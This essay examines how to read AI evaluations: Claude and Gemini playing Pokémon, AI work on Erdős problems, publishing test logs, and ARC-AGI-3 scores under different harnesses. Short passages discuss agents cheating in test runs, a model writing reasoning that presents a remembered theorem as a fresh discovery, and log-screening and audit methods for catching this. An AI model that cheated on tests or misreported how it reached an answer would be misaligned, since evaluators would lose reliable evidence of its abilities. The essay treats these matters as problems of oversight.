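In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), researchers spent over a hundred hours on the logs because the rejections alone didn't show what went wrong. The paper reports that both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent, so more money would probably not have helped. The researchers still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on their early ideas, despite having the same logs.

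In February 2025 Anthropic began publicly live-streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt at Pokémon Red, with the model's written reasoning shown beside the game. Kapoor and colleagues classify the project, Claude Plays Pokémon, as an open-world evaluation because it is a single long task that people judge by watching what the model does. Viewers saw Claude wander around a cave called Mt. Moon for days. They could not have known from the number of gym leaders it had beaten whether it was losing battles or failing to find the exit.

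Viewers could also learn about the harness, which let Claude keep notes and choose a place to walk to without pressing every button. In another stream that spring, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue with a harness that supplied a text map of the areas it had explored. Gemini got further than Claude, perhaps partly because of the map. Whether the harness helped is also a question for Claude Fable's completion of Pokémon FireRed in June 2026, which satisfied one of Ajeya Cotra's forecasts. A stream is a poor substitute for a text log, though, because hardly anyone will search hundreds of hours of video for one mistake.

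### The Erdős problems record

Thomas Bloom's website lists more than 1,200 problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Terence Tao started a wiki to track what AI has contributed to them. The wiki includes partial results and incorrect attempts as well as full solutions, and it distinguishes new proofs from those that turned out to match earlier work. This distinction matters because "open" on Bloom's site means roughly that nobody has pointed out a published solution. Scientific American reported, based on an early count from the wiki, that AI had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October 2025, mostly by searching the literature.

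Another community record, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, covers Erdős problems and questions from the website MathOverflow. Its reviewers label several kinds of unsuccessful or doubtful attempts separately.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unreviewed | Nobody in the community has reviewed it |
| Incorrect | It contains a mistake or invalid reasoning |
| Technicality | It answers the literal wording but not the intended problem |
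| Trivial | It follows immediately from known remarks or standard results |
| Partial | It makes some real progress but is far from a full solution |
| Plausible | It looks promising but is incomplete or unverified |

One of OpenAI's models offered Jenne and colleagues a graph with a single vertex as a counterexample. This would probably be a "technicality", but a simple count would have to list the problem as either solved or unsolved.

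A public record also lets strangers correct an entry. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto announced that he and Liam Price had obtained a fully autonomous AI solution to Erdős problem 333, the first such solution to an Erdős problem that humans had not already solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that within hours another user found a solution in a 1977 paper by Erdős. A complete log of the run would have revealed the earlier solution only if the model had opened that paper.

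Barreto and Price had more success in January with problem 728. Tao described the solution as "more or less" autonomous and added several qualifications. The AI had received feedback on its first attempt, and the website's community had worked out the problem's intended meaning. Nobody had found the same result in the literature, but people had found similar results with similar proofs.

The prompts matter here too. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem presented as unsolved, so he and Price made the problem seem easier in their prompts. Price also had a fresh copy of the chatbot check each draft until the solution looked workable, manually repeating a step that a harness automates. Someone who pasted in the bare problem once might get nothing useful and wrongly conclude that the original claim was false.

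Some organisations now attach logs to such records. By the end of October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems that Adamczewski and Bloom chose in August. Epoch AI (2026) lists all the solutions. For those from its own attempts, it links to the model's full transcript where it has published one.

### Objections to publishing logs

A log of a test usually contains the questions and often the answers, so publishing it can contaminate the test. Princeton University encrypts HAL's logs and offers visitors a script to decrypt them. The encryption stops automated scrapers from collecting readable text, but a person or a determined agent can still decrypt the logs. Delayed release is safer. First Proof published the logs from its third round alongside the results, which did little harm because each round uses new problems. If a benchmark stays in use, its owners could publish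 only the logs for retired questions.

Logs of real work may also contain customers' messages, medical details or passwords. Deleting names doesn't always hide people's identities, because the rest of a conversation can reveal them. Researchers can avoid much of this risk by giving the agent accounts created for the test, as they did for the iPhone app. When a test needs real data, Kirgis and colleagues recommend anonymising the logs and restricting access to independent evaluators. They propose the same for trade secrets. A company can reasonably refuse to show competitors its harness, but if it won't let any outsider see the logs, readers should give its claims less weight.

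Many logs are too long for anyone to read. At 250 words a minute, and assuming three words for every four tokens, one person would need about 60 years of full-time work to read the HAL logs. Much of the text repeats, since a harness typically resends earlier messages with each call, but language models still have to do most of the reading. Suppose agents cheated in 10 of 1,000 runs, and a model reading the logs catches 90% of the cheating but wrongly flags 2% of the honest runs. It will flag about 29 runs, 20 of them honest. A person can easily check 29 runs, but the model will have missed one case of cheating. Evaluators can estimate such error rates by comparing the model's labels with human ones on logs they did not use to write its instructions.

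**Written reasoning** is the least trustworthy part of a log. A model may remember a theorem from its training and then write out a derivation as if it had just discovered it, and some companies show only a summary of the reasoning. The harness's record of tool calls is firmer evidence because it shows which pages the model opened, even if the reasoning doesn't mention them. If readers suspect that a page supplied the answer, testers can block it and rerun the task. Adamczewski and Bloom went further by cutting off the internet and giving the model a fixed library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

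Companies that won't publish their logs could agree to random audits. The company would publish a hash of each log as soon as the run ended, to rule out later edits. An outside auditor would then choose 30 runs at random and read them in full. If people had secretly helped in 10% of the runs, the auditor would have a 96% chance of picking at least one of them. If they had helped in only 1%, the chance would be 26%, so detecting rare cheating requires a larger sample. The audit also fails if the company leaves embarrassing runs off the list of hashes, but the auditor can look for missing runs by comparing the list with the company's computing records.

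## What does a won bet or a passed challenge show about wider ability?

Even a complete log shows only that a system passed one test under certain conditions. Most people who follow these tests want to know whether the system has a more general ability, such as doing original mathematics or learning an unfamiliar task. They reason that the test seemed to require that ability, so a system that passes must have it.

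This reasoning works if a system without the ability would almost certainly fail. Suppose an onlooker thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has the ability. If 90% of systems with the ability would pass, but only 10% of those without it would, a pass should raise the onlooker's estimate to 69%. But if developers can train for the test, so that 60% of systems without the ability would also pass, a pass should raise the estimate only to 27%.

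| Why a pass can mislead | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The system took another route | A chess program examines enormous numbers of positions | Set a related task on which that route fails |
| Developers trained it for the test | A model practises on a million similar puzzles | Use hidden tasks of a new kind |
| The harness did the hard part | The software contains a strategy for each game | Run the same harness on unfamiliar games |
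| The success was very expensive | One run in a thousand works | Set a budget that includes failed runs |
| The task was a narrow slice of the ability | A model writes fine papers in one corner of number theory | Draw tasks at random from the whole field |

### One great paper or any great paper

When Daniel Litt bet against Tamay Besiroglu, he imagined that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. After conceding the bet, he told Be Giant, "That is definitely not true," though he added that it might be true in a year.

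In an interview with Epoch AI several months earlier, Litt gave two reasons why models are better at some mathematics than others. Developers probably have more training data in some fields, and some problems suit the models' tools. For example, a model can write code to search for a counterexample to an inequality, but code probably won't help with a conjecture about certain shapes in algebraic geometry.

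Human mathematicians are uneven too. Litt doubted that any other mathematician could prove all the theorems he proves, and suggested thinking of a model as one more mathematician with its own strengths and weaknesses. One great paper doesn't show that a person could write any other great paper. Inferring wider ability from one result is still safer for people, because we have centuries of experience with what else a good mathematician can usually do.

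Litt also found that a model's strengths can replace skills that people need. At the time of the bet, the models already had far more mathematical knowledge than any person, and he thought a human with that knowledge would almost certainly be doing very good research. Since the models weren't, he concluded they lacked something essential. Some of the missing abilities turned out to be easier to acquire than he expected, and others unnecessary.

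In the Epoch AI interview, for example, he had said that the biggest obstacle to good autonomous research was the models' inability to do any task that takes a person six months. In June, ChatGPT solved a First Proof problem that had taken two people four to five months, and it had at most a day. Because it didn't have to work for months, its success is poor evidence that it could manage a task that does require months of work, such as running a long experiment.

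### The ARC-AGI tests

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to make such substitutions harder. He and his colleagues define AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. In the first test, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but harder puzzles, which take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds.

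Developers could still train for this format by having a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and learn from the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its reasoning, used the numbers that ARC puzzles usually assign to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much seeing them helped.

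A small model's result gives a stronger reason not to equate these puzzles with general intelligence, because a model of that size is unlikely to be good at much else. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. The previous year's winning score was 24.03%, on the private leaderboard.

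ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, with 55 of the hidden games used for testing commercial models and 55 for the prize competition.

An AI's score on each level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the number the AI takes, squared, up to a cap. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and ten times as many would earn 1%. Later levels count for more. At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

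The foundation says humans can solve every game. It tested each game on ten members of the public and kept the ones that at least two people finished, so a typical person might fail many of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of human play that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

The prize competition is separate from the leaderboard for commercial models. ARC Prize offered $2 million in total for 2026, and its rules required entrants to publish their code before receiving official private scores. Their systems ran without internet access, so they couldn't call GPT or Claude. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

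A winning entry is evidence of what a team can build for the test as well as what its model can do. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard, using an open model on a single graphics card. The system did not train on the test games, but it recorded confirmed and rejected rules in files. The team also compressed the model and trained it further to work in this setup. Frieder attributes the score to many such choices, not to any one component.

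### Did GPT-6.2 Astra score 100% or 70%?

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but it used an adapted setup. It scored 70.3% on the standard one. Other models show similar gaps.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
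| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

The setups differ mainly in what the model retains between moves. In the standard setup, the model keeps any notes it writes, but the software discards its private reasoning after every move. The adapted setup keeps that reasoning and summarises older parts of a long game.

OpenAI argued for the adapted setup in July. It found that under the original settings, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh at every move and lost the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses the changed settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so the higher score better represents what customers get. The changed settings are also closer to the conditions for human testers, who could remember why they had made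 their last move.

The case for the standard setup is that it tests every company's model under the same conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in this setup, deciding for itself what to write down. A model that needs special memory features to do well might struggle in software without them.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best standard score. But the headline overstates the harness's role. The adapted setup contains no strategies for the games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar settings. The two models' scores come from different sets of games, but the gap is so large that GPT-6 Astra itself probably deserves much of the credit.

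The 100% is the right score for deciding whether any AI system can learn these games as efficiently as people. A fair comparison between models uses the same setup for each. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's adapted score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's standard score of 7.8%, when the fair comparison was Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%.

Neither score accounts for cost. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game plus $5 for each game they finished. ARC Prize's testing policy now limits a run to $10,000. Every published GPT-6 Astra run cost more than that, so a strict limit would have cut them all short.

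### What the perfect score leaves open

GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that ARC-AGI-3 does not measure general intelligence, because a model that improved enormously on such a measure should improve on most other things too. Its standard score on ARC-AGI-3 was eight times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to The Next Web, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, the same score as its predecessor. Individual results changed a lot in both directions. For example, the model hallucinated much less on a test of knowledge but got worse at scientific programming.

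The test also requires a player to infer an unstated goal, and GPT-6.2 Astra did this perfectly in the games. Yet *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model has extreme difficulty working out what a user wants. This is one writer's judgement and a summary of mostly negative feedback, not a measurement. It is still a plausible example of an ability that doesn't carry over, because a game confirms when the player has reached the goal, while a user's request often includes no such signal.

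ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### When is it fair to change the test?

People who respond to a passed test by proposing a harder one are often accused of **moving the goalposts**, or changing what counts as success after seeing the result. Litt told Epoch AI that this happens easily in mathematics because the best time to judge a problem's difficulty is often after someone has solved it. When a model finds a proof, a critic can look at it and decide that the problem was never hard.

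Sometimes, however, a test turns out to be a bad proxy for the ability people cared about. Litt handled this well by conceding the bet and then explaining which of his assumptions had been wrong. Someone who refuses to concede keeps the original claim and finds a reason why the result doesn't count.

A simple check is whether whoever set the challenge said beforehand what a pass would show. ARC Prize mostly did. In its paper, it defined beating ARC-AGI-3 as matching human efficiency on unfamiliar private games, and said that new versions would be necessary as AI improved. The foundation says it also stated at launch that a top score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". In September it accepted that GPT-6 Astra had reached human efficiency, and admitted it had wrongly expected AI to need many more actions than people even when the AI won. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline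 on 96% of levels.

The foundation did change one rule after launch. It had said that official scores would use no harness, because it didn't want to reward software written for particular games, but it now also publishes scores from the adapted setup. This helped the AI companies, and it fits the reason for the original rule, since that setup isn't specific to these games.

But if the foundation answers every passed test with a harder one, no result will persuade it that AI has reached human-level intelligence. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can create original ideas. It could avoid much of the next argument over what a pass means by stating at launch what it would conclude from one.

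Gary Marcus also has a reasonable defence. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the result impressive but not proof of AGI. He had already agreed with Miles Brundage on ten tasks that would be strong evidence of AGI, and ARC-AGI-3 was not one of them. He added that the key question was how robust the model's new abilities are. He can't fairly use robustness as a standard for later models until he says what result would satisfy him.

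Enthusiasts can also change the standard after the result, by deciding that a pass shows more than the test's designers said it would. The Next Web accuses OpenAI of this, saying it declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. OpenAI had at least published its argument for the adapted setup five weeks before it launched GPT-6 Astra.

### What does a failure show?

A failed test is good evidence against an ability only if a system with the ability would probably have passed. For the onlooker who starts at 20%, a failure on the good test, which 90% of systems with the ability pass, should lower the estimate to about 3%. If the setup is so poor that only 30% of systems with the ability would pass, and 2% of those without it, a failure should lower the estimate only to 15%, but a pass should raise it to 79%. A high score in a difficult setup is therefore much stronger evidence than a low score.

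The early ARC-AGI-3 results show how easily people can misread a failure. In May, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that the ARC Prize Foundation had studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed their scores of under 1% to three recurring reasoning errors. Two months later, OpenAI traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion to the memory settings. The settings don't explain everything, because the model still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human after they were changed.

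OpenAI investigated the low scores because they were hard to reconcile with the model's other achievements, such as finishing Pokémon FireRed. That was a sensible reason to check the setup, but a company has much more reason to look for faults when its model does badly than when it does well. Outsiders therefore need to examine the successes with the same care.

A model's score can also depend on its harness. Researchers at Duke University built a harness using three of the public games, and the foundation then tested it on games the researchers hadn't seen. On one game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another, the model scored 0% with and without it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to new games, but this one carried over well to the first game. The model's original zero on that game therefore didn't show that it was unable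 to play it. The zero on the second game may not show that either, since a different harness might have worked.

Budgets can also turn a slow success into a failure. The foundation stops a model once it has taken five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that would have finished at six times the human number gets zero instead of 2.8%. This hardly affects the overall score, but it means that a zero doesn't show that the model can't solve the level.

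Sceptics and enthusiasts should therefore account for the setup in the same way whether a system succeeds or fails. A sceptic who attributes the 100% score to the model and its memory settings together must also attribute the scores below 1% to both. To make a failure count as strong evidence, a tester can let someone who expects success choose the harness, prompts and budget in advance, then run the system on hidden tasks. If it still fails, its supporters can't easily blame the setup.
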